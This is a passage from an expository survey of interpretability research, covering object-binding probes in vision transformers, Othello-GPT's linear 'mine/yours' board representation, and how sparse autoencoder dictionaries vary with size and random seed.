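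*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, tested how well a probe distinguishes objects of the same class in ordinary photographs. The probe correctly answered "different" less often for two objects of the same class than for two of different classes. In the layers where this gap was largest, it was 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in its successor, DINOv3. The gap remained at about 13 points when Singal compared only pairs at similar distances or objects of similar size. A rule based only on how similar two vectors are had gaps of 4.8 and 6.0 points, so general resemblance does not account for all of the probe's gap. On COCO, another set of photographs, the gap was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 for objects smaller than 24 patches. Vision transformers do encode some difference between two objects of the same class,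 but a probe detects it less reliably than the difference between objects of different classes.

Distance also matters within a single object. In DINOv3 the average probability of "same object" for two patches on a large object fell from 0.74 when they were less than 3 patches apart to 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. Since Singal trained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, 0.50 means that it could not decide. A simple curve fits the decline:

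P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

The part that depends on distance shrinks to about 37 per cent of its value every λ patches, and *c* is the level where the curve flattens. For DINOv3 on COCO, λ was about 5.5 patches and *c* about 0.43. Singal puts little weight on the exact value of λ, which varies with the probe, but he found some decline with all three kinds of probe he tried, and also in CLIP. He argues that the constant part reflects the object's class more than its identity.

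The probe also grouped a part with its whole, such as a handle with its mug, as readily as it grouped two patches of the whole. But its training labels counted all patches inside one outline, handle included, as the same object, so this result reflects the labels more than how the model divides up mugs. It is therefore weak evidence against one of Quine's alternatives, that the model's states stand for undetached parts.

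The signal's decline with distance is more of an obstacle to treating it as a representation of individual objects. Identity is transitive, so if the front of a train belongs to the same object as its middle, and the middle to the same object as its rear, then the front and rear belong to the same object too. A signal that links neighbouring patches but fades between distant ones is not transitive, and in that respect it is more like what Quine called similarity. A later layer could still recover the whole train by following the links between neighbouring patches from one end to the other. An experimenter could test for this by disrupting the signal only in the middle of the train and checking whether a classifier reading the later layers then outlines two trains instead of one.

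## Othello-GPT: whose piece is on the square

Nobody can list everything an image model might represent about a photograph, so researchers may be probing for the wrong things. The state of a board game is easier to specify. At any point in a game of Othello, each of the 64 squares is empty or holds a black or white disc, and a short program can work out which from the moves so far. Even so, the first researchers to look for the board inside a network trained on Othello got its description partly wrong. They classified discs as black or white, but later work found that the network represents whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

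### A network that sees only moves

Othello starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares. Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The discs in between then flip to the player's colour. A disc never leaves its square, but it can change colour many times.

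In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start of the game, such as C5 or D6. Its only task was to predict the next token. Its input did not include the board, the colours of the discs, which squares were neighbours or which discs had flipped.

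Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on championship games, from a set of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the second version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, against 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check that the network had not just memorised games, they removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and retrained the network. The error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

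### Probing for black and white

The researchers then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty, using the activation vector at the latest move. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate, in per cent, that each kind of probe reached in any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
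| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Probes did better than chance even on the untrained network, which served as the control, because random weights still pass on some information about the moves. The nonlinear probe, which has one hidden layer, did little better than the linear probe there, so it could not compute the board from scrambled moves by itself. On the trained networks, it did far better than the linear probe. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

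To test whether the network uses this information, they edited it. Suppose D4 holds a white disc. They adjusted the activation *h* in small steps, each of which made the probe more inclined to answer "black" for D4:

h ← h − α ∂L/∂h

Here *L* is the probe's loss on the board the researchers wanted, and α is the step size. They edited the activations from the fourth layer to the last, because the activations at earlier moves still represented the original board and later layers could use them. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its original colour, and the change lasted only after they had repeated the edit in several layers.

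If the edited board allows five legal moves, the network's five most probable moves should be exactly those. Each legal move missing from the top five counts as one error, and so does each illegal move among them. Over 1,000 positions, the edited network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, editing reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have memorised what follows on such boards, so this is strong evidence that its predictions depend on the state the probe reads. The edits also show what an error in the network's representation would look like, because the edited state is false of the actual game and the network predicts moves that would be legal if it were true.

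Li and colleagues repeated the edit on each square to see which squares affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also affected the prediction, as one would expect if the network had learned something about what makes a move good.

### Mine and yours

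The linear probes' failure depended on how the squares were labelled. Neel Nanda discovered this in a personal project, written up as *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. The paper that followed, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), uses probes that classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. On the network trained on random games, linear probes for colour were at most 75.0 per cent accurate, while linear probes for ownership were between 90.9 and 99.6 per cent accurate, depending on the layer. The best of these also beat the nonlinear probes for colour, which reached 98.7 per cent.

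Some algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For a disc on a given square, let *c* be +1 if it is black and −1 if it is white. Let *m* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Let *o* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Then

o = c × m, and therefore c = o × m.

Suppose a linear probe can read *o* from the activations and classifies a disc as black when *ao* + *b* is positive and white when it is negative. If the disc belongs to the player about to move, *o* is 1 and the result is *a* + *b*. That disc is black on black's turn and white on white's turn, so *a* + *b* would have to be positive in one case and negative in the other, which is impossible for any fixed *a* and *b*.

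It doesn't help to let the probe read the mover as well, giving ao + km + b:

| o | m | True colour | Probe's result | Must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Black | a + k + b | Positive |
| −1 | −1 | Black | −a − k + b | Positive |
| +1 | −1 | White | a − k + b | Negative |
| −1 | +1 | White | −a + k + b | Negative |

Adding the first two results gives 2b, which must be positive, and adding the last two also gives 2b, which must be negative. Linear probes for object binding in images fail for the same reason, because there too the answer depends on a product. A hidden layer removes the difficulty:

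c = max(0, o + m) + max(0, −o − m) − 1

When *o* and *m* agree, one of the first two terms is 2 and the result is +1. When they differ, both terms are 0 and the result is −1. An empty square, with *o* set to 0, correctly gives 0. Two hidden units per square are therefore enough to turn ownership into colour, so the nonlinear probes of 2022 could have done this conversion themselves.

The algebra also roughly predicts the low accuracy of a linear colour probe. If the probe recognises empty squares, which are about 53 per cent of the total, and guesses the colour of the rest, it will be right about 53 + 23.5 = 76.5 per cent of the time. Nanda and colleagues measured 75.0 per cent accuracy, and the first study's lowest error rate corresponds to 79.6 per cent.

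Tracking ownership is useful to a network in this task because one rule for legal moves then covers both players. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that the network predicts moves for black and white by turns, and that the rule for a legal move distinguishes only between the player's own discs and the opponent's. A rule stated in terms of colour would need two versions, or an extra step to work out whose turn it is. They found that linear probes for ownership worked even on an Othello network with a single layer.

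Nanda and colleagues also had a much simpler way to make their edits. To turn a disc on D4 from "yours" into "mine", they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for D4 to the activations at each layer. This gave an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the step-by-step method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and gave an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without an edit.

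### Right squares, wrong property

The 2022 probes had the right objects, since the network does keep track of individual squares, but they tested for the wrong property, colour instead of ownership. If you know whose turn it is, colour and ownership determine each other, so the activations carry equal information about both, and no measure of information could distinguish between them. If you don't know whose turn it is, neither property determines the other. A researcher who looked only at positions with black to move would not have noticed the difference, because in those positions "black" and "mine" apply to exactly the same discs.

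A successful intervention does not immediately show whether the network represents colour or ownership, because turning a white disc black on a given turn also transfers it from one player to the other. This explains why edits guided by the colour probes worked so well. Nanda and colleagues' edits favour ownership because they used a single fixed direction for all positions. If that direction meant "black", adding it on white's turn would have given the disc to the wrong player. The edits averaged 0.10 errors, too few for them to have failed on half the test games, provided those games stopped on both players' turns, as a varied set would. The network's attention also favours ownership. Some of its attention heads, the components that bring in information from other positions in the move sequence, take it only from the current player's earlier moves, and others only from the opponent's.

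Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions", and say that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. Suppose a network that calculates gravity has a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. There is a reason to prefer the second description, because Newton's law uses the squared distance and a later layer that computes the force can use the unit's value directly. Describing Othello pieces by owner rather than by colour has the same advantage.

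Because discs never move in Othello, the probes cannot distinguish a state about the square D4 from a state about the disc on it. Both are "mine" at the same times, just as rabbits and Quine's undetached rabbit parts are present at the same times. A game like chess, in which pieces move, would let probes tell the two apart. The number of directions doesn't show which objects and concepts the network represents either. The linear probe has 64 × 3 = 192 directions because it was designed to have one for each square and status. It would have 192 whether or not the network had a general way of marking discs as "mine" on every square.

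In Chalmers's terms, each reading is closer to a proposition than to a concept, because "D4 is mine" can be true or false. He also counts map-like representations as propositional, even when they are not built like sentences, and a board of 64 such readings is map-like.

### A bag of local rules

A person would keep track of the board by updating it after every move. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, too few to do this for a game of up to 60 moves, because each update depends on the one before. It must therefore work out the board some other way.

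*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report on the forum LessWrong, proposed that the network combines many independent rules, each about a small part of the board. One rule is that if A4 has been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. When the rule is wrong, the network takes more layers to reach the right answer for those squares.

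The researchers found similar local structure in how the network works out legal moves from the board. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, each a line of the opponent's discs ending in one of the player's own. The researchers identified 610 units that were active almost exactly when one of a small group of these patterns was present. Such units in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2 per cent of the patterns. Switching off one of these units in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 per cent on average and barely changed the others. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability of the corresponding move by 15 per cent on average, so those units normally lower it. The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm.

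Readers who replied to the report questioned whether a tidier solution was possible, because when the network processes the latest move, the finished boards from earlier moves become available only in the last layers, too late to help. One reply added that even a neat algorithm would look like many unrelated local checks if all its steps ran at once. The local rules describe how the network computes the board, and many of the units involved respond to patterns of "mine" and "yours", so the rules are compatible with the claim that the network represents the board. However, the representation may be unreliable in positions where the rules fail.

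The network does not always seem to need its representation of the board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues checked which layer first had all 64 squares right and which first had the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game onwards, the moves sometimes came first, and more often towards the end. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be enough. The pattern persisted when the researchers required only 90 per cent of the squares to be right, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal. Yet editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average against 1.988 without an edit. The researchers suggest that the network has several ways of reaching the same answer, or that it makes a rough prediction early and refines it with the board later.

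Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that trained networks often capture real regularities, but that their competence is spread across locally reliable fragments and their variables often fail to match the domain's natural ones. Othello-GPT fits the first part of this description better than the second, because its variables looked unnatural only while researchers thought of the board as black and white.

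### What the network learns next

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report finding very similar board features across the models, and matching those features to the board without labelled examples with up to 99 per cent accuracy. This makes it unlikely that the board representation is peculiar to Othello-GPT, which is a single small network. The similarity doesn't show how much the models rely on these features.

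Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked instead at inductive bias, which is a learner's tendency to guess in some ways rather than others about cases beyond the few examples it has seen. They reasoned that if a network has learned to represent games as boards, it should learn a new task about Othello by treating two games that reach the same board alike.

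They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network briefly on 100 labelled examples. Then they recorded its answers for other positions. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels and computed two scores:

respecting the board = P(same answer | same board)

distinguishing boards = 1 − P(same answer | different boards)

The researchers rescaled both scores so that an uninformative model would get 0 and a perfect one would get 1. Both scores are necessary because a network that always gives the same answer would get a perfect score for treating identical boards alike, even though it can't distinguish different boards. The test depends only on whether two games have reached the same board, so the choice between colour and ownership doesn't affect it.

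The table compares networks that had first learned to predict Othello moves with networks that started from random weights. The last column comes from a separate task, in which the networks learned to tell whether black or white had more discs.

| Network | Respecting the board | Distinguishing boards | Accuracy on "who has more discs?" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4 |
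| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.468 | 0.896 | 82.1 |
| Mamba-2, trained on Othello | 0.653 | 0.694 | 97.0 |

Training on Othello did not make the transformer better at treating move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and it made the transformer worse at distinguishing sequences that lead to different boards. Mamba-2, which has a different architecture, improved on one of these measures and got worse on the other. All the trained networks predict legal moves almost perfectly, so Vafa and colleagues conclude that a model can predict well without an inductive bias toward the board.

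They suggest that the networks instead group together boards that allow the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 at distinguishing boards with different ones, and all five kinds of network they tested showed a gap in this direction. They also trained Mamba, a relative of Mamba-2, to output the whole board. Its boards often contained mistakes but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. They conclude that the network recovers "enough of" the board to determine which moves are legal.

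This can be reconciled with the probing results. A probe that classifies 99.5 per cent of squares correctly would get all 64 right only about 73 per cent of the time if its errors were independent (0.995⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73). The probe could therefore make mistakes on many boards, and those mistakes could well fall on squares that don't matter for the next move.

The scores are also harder to interpret than the probe results. The labels are random, so two boards that differ by a single disc are as likely to get different labels as any other two. A network that represents each square separately would have similar activations for both boards, and after 100 examples it might give them the same answer. Such a network is much better suited to deciding who has more discs, since it only has to add up the squares, and training on Othello helped a great deal on that task. The main test also used only positions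 from the first ten moves, reached by playing the same moves in different orders, and the networks were not the original Othello-GPT. The test is evidence against the idea that the board organises everything these networks learn about Othello, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that they represent the board when predicting moves.

### The world and the list of moves

Whether such a network has a "world model" depends on what the term means. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that separates the world from the data. The world *W* is whatever produces the data, and an observation function α turns a state of the world into an input. One part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations, and the rest, f₂, turns those into an output. The activations contain a world model if there is a simplified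 description of the world, given by a function φ, that a function *g* can read from them:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every state *w* of the world, at least approximately.

Both φ and *g* must come from classes of simple functions chosen beforehand, since otherwise almost anything would qualify. In Othello, *w* is the game with its board and discs, and α records only the squares where players placed discs. The function φ labels every square "mine", "yours" or "empty", and *g* is the linear probe. If φ gives colours instead, no linear *g* works, but a small nonlinear one does. Both descriptions of the board can therefore satisfy the definition, depending on which functions count as simple.

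A world model is *learned*, in their sense, if no equally simple function could read the same description straight from the data. Part of the Othello board fails this test. Whether C4 is occupied, for example, is a linear function of the moves, because it depends only on whether "C4" is on the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that the "empty" direction for a square is close to the opposite of what the first layer passes on when someone has played there. The list also shows who placed each disc, because the players alternate between odd and even moves unless one has to pass. It doesn't show in any simple way which discs have flipped since.

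The network does seem to compute which discs the latest move flipped. Linear probes could detect these discs, scoring up to 97 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. When the researchers removed this signal for one disc, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped. Measured against those moves, the predictions had 0.486 errors on average, compared with 1.686 without the edit.

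To check whether a model is learned, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest probing a random function of the input, which an untrained network provides. In the first study, probes for colour on an untrained network reached about 75 per cent accuracy, but Nanda and colleagues report at most 37 per cent for their linear probe on an untrained network, less than one would get by always answering "empty". The trained network's 99.6 per cent is far above both figures. The same check matters for the maps of places that researchers have found in language models, because simple word statistics also contain some geographic information.

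A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output either. The full board meets this condition because different boards can allow the same legal moves. A record of only the legal moves would not, because the network learned to output those. Linear probes classify 99 per cent of the squares correctly, which they could hardly do if Othello-GPT represented only the legal moves. In that case, the claim that it has a world model would be trivial.

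Finally, the world model is *causal* if it predicts part of the output, even when researchers change the activations. The edits to the board support this for legal moves. It would be *complete* if it determined the whole output, but the late-game shortcuts make that doubtful. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite the Othello network's "brittle heuristics" as a sign that a world model may explain only part of what a network does.

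Their definition concerns what is inside a fixed network, whereas Vafa and colleagues measure how a network changes when it learns something new. A network could therefore meet the definition and still do badly on the inductive-bias test, if it used the board to predict moves but learned new tasks without using it. Conversely, a table listing the right answer for every sequence of moves in noughts and crosses would play perfectly without containing a model of the game in this sense. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems such as chatbots is a local world model, one that holds only for a limited range of inputs.

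## Lists of a model's concepts: sparse dictionaries and directions tied to words

The researchers who probed Othello-GPT knew from the rules of the game to look for representations of the board's 64 squares. General text has no comparable list of things to look for, so many researchers first use an algorithm to find a long list of directions in a model's activations, then try to work out what each direction represents. The result resembles an inventory of the model's concepts, which raises the question of whether its length measures how many concepts the model has.

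### How a sparse autoencoder makes its list

The usual algorithm is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the stored activations of a larger one. It turns each activation *x* into a set of strengths, one for every entry in the list, and then tries to rebuild *x* from those strengths alone. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as

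f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training sets the numbers in *W* and *b*. The function σ turns negative values into zeros, so most entries are inactive for any one activation. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary, and it usually contains many more directions than the activation has numbers.

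Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The penalty S(f) grows as more entries become active or their strengths increase, and λ sets its weight. Some versions add a term that reactivates entries that have become inactive. Others, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths.

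Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and S(f) is the sum of the strengths. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild the activation exactly using strengths of 3 and 4, with a penalty of 7λ. If the dictionary also contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), that entry alone can rebuild the activation exactly with a strength of 5 and a penalty of 5λ, so training favours it. The loss rewards short, accurate descriptions of activations, whether or not their entries match concepts that the model uses.

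After training, the dictionary's entries are identified only by number. To describe an entry, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active, and a person or a language model writes down what they have in common. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored such descriptions by how well they could be used to distinguish 100 passages on which the entry was active from 100 on which it was not. For dictionaries of 32,768 entries, the average score was 0.72 out of 1. These descriptions are not limited to a fixed set of labels, as the names in Network Dissection are, but they can still be wrong about what the passages share.

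The Claude 3 Sonnet features that Chalmers discusses come from the best-known dictionaries of this kind, which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained in 2024. In their dictionary of 34 million entries, the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge had a direction similar to those for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. The researchers found entries for only some of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name them all. The dictionary may have been too short, or the model may have no separate direction for some boroughs and represent them by combining directions for, say, London, a district and a name.

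### What changes when the list gets longer

A longer dictionary can add entries for the missing boroughs, but it also changes existing entries, so its length may not approach a count of the model's concepts. Leask and colleagues describe an earlier dictionary with one entry for base64, a way of writing data as a string of characters. A larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

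In a related effect, feature absorption, a general entry is inactive on some inputs that fit its description. In Paulo and Belrose's example, an entry for words that start with L may be inactive on "lion" if the dictionary also has an entry for "lion". Both effects appear in a series of dictionaries that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained on gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns each text into a single vector (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). The table groups inputs by how they begin and gives the percentage of each group on which the dictionary's entry for "a" was active.

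| Size of dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100.0 | 96.2 | 87.7 | 99.3 |
| 2,048 | 100.0 | 23.6 | 33.9 | 38.8 |
| 131,072 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 93.2 | 98.0 |

The middle dictionary has separate entries for "ab", "ap" and "as", each active on most inputs that start with those letters. Their directions also contain some of the general "a" direction. The direction for "ab" is roughly 0.85 times a pure "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction. Someone with only this dictionary might conclude that the model represents an initial "a" except before certain letters. All three dictionaries describe the same embedding model, so these exceptions come from the dictionary rather than the model.

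To find out how much of a larger dictionary is new, Leask and colleagues moved entries from one dictionary to another, a method they call stitching. They worked mainly with eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries. If adding an entry from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the entry supplies information the smaller one lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the combined dictionary represents the same information twice, and the researchers can replace the overlapping old entries with the new one. In practice, they sorted entries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. Entries that scored below 0.7 against everything in the smaller GPT-2 dictionary usually improved its reconstruction.

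By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary were new. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to the closest entry in the smallest dictionary was only about 0.3. On text where this entry was active, the smallest dictionary's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the second-smallest dictionary's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. So the smallest dictionary was missing something, rather than just describing it more coarsely.

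The rest of the growth came from dividing and combining old entries. Some entries in larger dictionaries resembled several entries in a smaller one, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary could have six entries, one for each property, and use two for each object, such as *blue* and *square*. Or it could have nine entries, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, for the same reason that it favoured (0.6, 0.8) above. If (1, 0) stands for blue and (0, 1) for square, (0.6, 0.8) is an entry for blue squares. A researcher who counted entries would get nine for a model that distinguishes six properties.

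### Einstein, in parts

If large dictionaries contain such combinations, it should be possible to split them into their parts. Leask and colleagues did this by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. The first had 49,152 entries, and the second had to describe the direction of each one using about four of its own 2,304 directions. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into directions for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E.

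As a check, the researchers showed GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of an entry's parts and asked it to pick the original entry from five candidates. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, so the parts carry information about the whole. The parts also closely resembled the entries of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, so the second autoencoder did not produce a new set of concepts.

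But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the original directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The second autoencoder's training also favours reusing a short list of directions, whether or not the model builds its representation of Einstein from them. Removing the part for Germany could help test its label. If the label is right, the model should become worse at giving Einstein's nationality but no worse at giving his profession.

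Leask and colleagues call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of entries that cannot be divided further. Their small dictionaries were incomplete, and many entries in their large ones could be divided. They conclude that no single size gives a canonical list and that researchers should choose the size to suit the task. They studied only two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and none of the very large dictionaries. Still, anyone who reports a number of concepts would need a reason to prefer one dictionary size, and the loss function does not provide one.

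### The same data, another seed

Even at a fixed size, the list depends on the random weights a sparse autoencoder starts from. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. The order of entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that pairs entries one-to-one across the two dictionaries with the highest possible average similarity. They did this separately for the directions that read from the activation (the rows of W_enc) and those that rebuild it (the columns of W_dec). They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

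Dictionaries of 32,768 entries for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42 per cent of their entries, and dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in each had no match in any of the other eight. Pooling the nine would therefore give about 103,000 entries that appear only once (9 × 0.35 × 32,768), over three times the number in any single dictionary.

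Many of the unmatched entries had good descriptions. One, with a score of 0.87, was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary was active on fragments inside longer words. A sensible label therefore doesn't show that an entry belongs to a fixed inventory. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a list of the features the model uses.

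The percentages also depend on how the dictionaries were built and trained, so they aren't fixed properties of the models. Overlap was higher for smaller dictionaries and for older kinds of autoencoder that use a sparsity penalty instead of TopK, and it rose with longer training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, a 2026 paper, measured the effect of training with a stricter threshold of 0.9. Dictionaries of 16,384 entries trained from different starting points reached an overlap of 19.8 per cent after about 200 million activations, and the figure was still rising with more training. When the researchers trained dictionaries repeatedly on only 12,288 different activations, the overlap was close to zero. A low match rate may therefore mean that the dictionaries needed more training.

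*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stable entries, those that reappear across runs, carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the model's output. Individual unstable entries have little effect and tend to respond to rare details of spelling or wording. But they are not simply noise, because groups of them often cover the same small region of activation space from one run to the next, such as the same plane, while dividing it up differently.

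### Seven days or one circle

The days of the week show how this can happen. A model might represent each day by its own direction, in which case a dictionary with seven entries would be the right description. Or it might place the days around a circle in a plane, like the hours on a clock. If *u* and *v* are two directions at right angles and Monday is day 0, the activation for day *k* would then contain

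r cos(2πk/7) u + r sin(2πk/7) v.

Here *r* is the radius of the circle. Moving forward by *n* days means rotating by *n* sevenths of a full turn. Saturday is day 5, so three days later is day 8, which is one step past a full turn and therefore Tuesday. This description has a single variable, the position in the week, which takes up two dimensions and has seven named values.

A sparse autoencoder can describe the circle in several ways. It could use seven entries, one pointing at each day, with one active at a time. It could also use three entries spaced 120 degrees apart, with at most two active at once. If all three turn by the same angle, they still rebuild every day exactly. Two training runs could therefore produce different sets of three entries, with no good matches between them, even though both sets span the same plane.

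Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues (2024), who found a group of dictionary entries for GPT-2 whose reconstructions of weekday names form a circle. Engels and colleagues also intervened on circles of this kind in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and report evidence that those models use them in calendar arithmetic. If so, a list of seven weekday features leaves out the order of the days, which the models use.

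Peng and colleagues point out that separate features can also produce a curve if their strengths rise and fall together in the right pattern, so the shape alone doesn't show that the model uses position on the circle. They recover such shapes for dates and colours from small sets of dictionary entries. A better test is to rotate the activation by two sevenths of a turn for every starting day. If the model uses position on the circle, every answer should move by two days, whereas with seven unrelated features there would be no reason to expect one rotation to work for every day.

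### What it would take for a list to be unique

Peng and colleagues put forward their theory in October 2026 in answer to the doubts about size and seed. They start from an assumption that would make a definite list possible. Each activation f(x) is a sum of a few directions taken from a fixed list of *M*:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

For any input *x*, at most *K* of the strengths z are above zero. The directions must also differ enough from one another that researchers can work out the strengths from the activation. Peng and colleagues call the items on this list atomic features.

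They add the condition that every combination of *K* features occurs, with strengths that vary freely, and prove that the list is then unique apart from its order. No other dictionary that describes the activations exactly can use fewer than *K* entries at a time. A dictionary with fewer entries in total would need at least 2*K* at a time for some inputs.

The coloured shapes show why strengths matter. If blue and square always occur with equal strength, a single direction, *blue + square*, can describe every blue square, and there is no basis for choosing between six entries and nine. Now suppose one activation is 3 × *blue* + 1 × *square* and another is 1 × *blue* + 3 × *square*. No multiple of *blue + square* equals either of them, so the dictionary needs separate entries for *blue* and *square*. Real concepts may not vary this freely, since some never occur together and others nearly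 always do.

The theorem concerns complete and exact dictionaries, which nobody has. A second result covers dictionaries that are too short. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which feature *i* is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features after the *m* most common. A well-trained dictionary of size *m* recovers, at least approximately, every feature with

p_i ≥ C · T(m),

where *C* is a constant. It must also allow the right number of active entries. Longer dictionaries should then keep the common features and add rarer ones. The guarantee is modest. If the shares fall off as 1/i², the number of features it covers grows only with the square root of *m*, so a dictionary must be four times as long to double it. In simulations Peng and colleagues recovered many more.

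They tested what this implies on gemini-embedding-2 and a second embedding model, llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 entries:

- About 70 per cent of the entries in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match, with a similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary (72.6 per cent for the first model and 69.4 for the second).
- Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their entries. For principal components, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, the median was 1 per cent and the maximum 15.
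- On spelling, geography and biological species, the largest dictionaries were the best at recovering general and specific categories alike. In the table above, the entry for "a" breaks up and then returns.

Peng and colleagues explain the return of the "a" entry by imagining a dictionary with only a few entries for pets. With one entry, it learns a mixture that is active for every pet. With two, it learns *pet and dog* and *pet and cat*, and no entry is active for pets in general. With three, it can learn *pet*, *dog* and *cat*. The limit on active entries also matters, since "a" no longer split when the smaller dictionaries could use as many entries at once as the largest. If this explanation is right, the directions near the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet are similar because each contains part of a shared San Francisco direction. A dictionary with a weaker sparsity penalty would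 then separate out that shared direction, though nobody has tested this on Claude.

These results can be reconciled with the comparison of seeds. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between small dictionaries, and the entries that all nine runs shared were among the most frequently active. Peng and colleagues likewise found that common entries were more likely to persist. Most dictionaries may recover a core of common features but differ in a long tail of rarer ones.

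Whether that core consists of atoms is less certain. Peng and colleagues say themselves that one could take so strong a conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumption behind it. All the tests used embedding models, whose single vector per text is a different thing from the activations inside a chat model. Matching directions also don't show that the models use them. And where one feature is active whenever another is, as *animal* is whenever *dog* is, the theory doesn't fix the directions uniquely. For any λ ≥ 0,

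z_animal a_animal + z_dog a_dog = (z_animal + λz_dog) a_animal + z_dog (a_dog − λa_animal).

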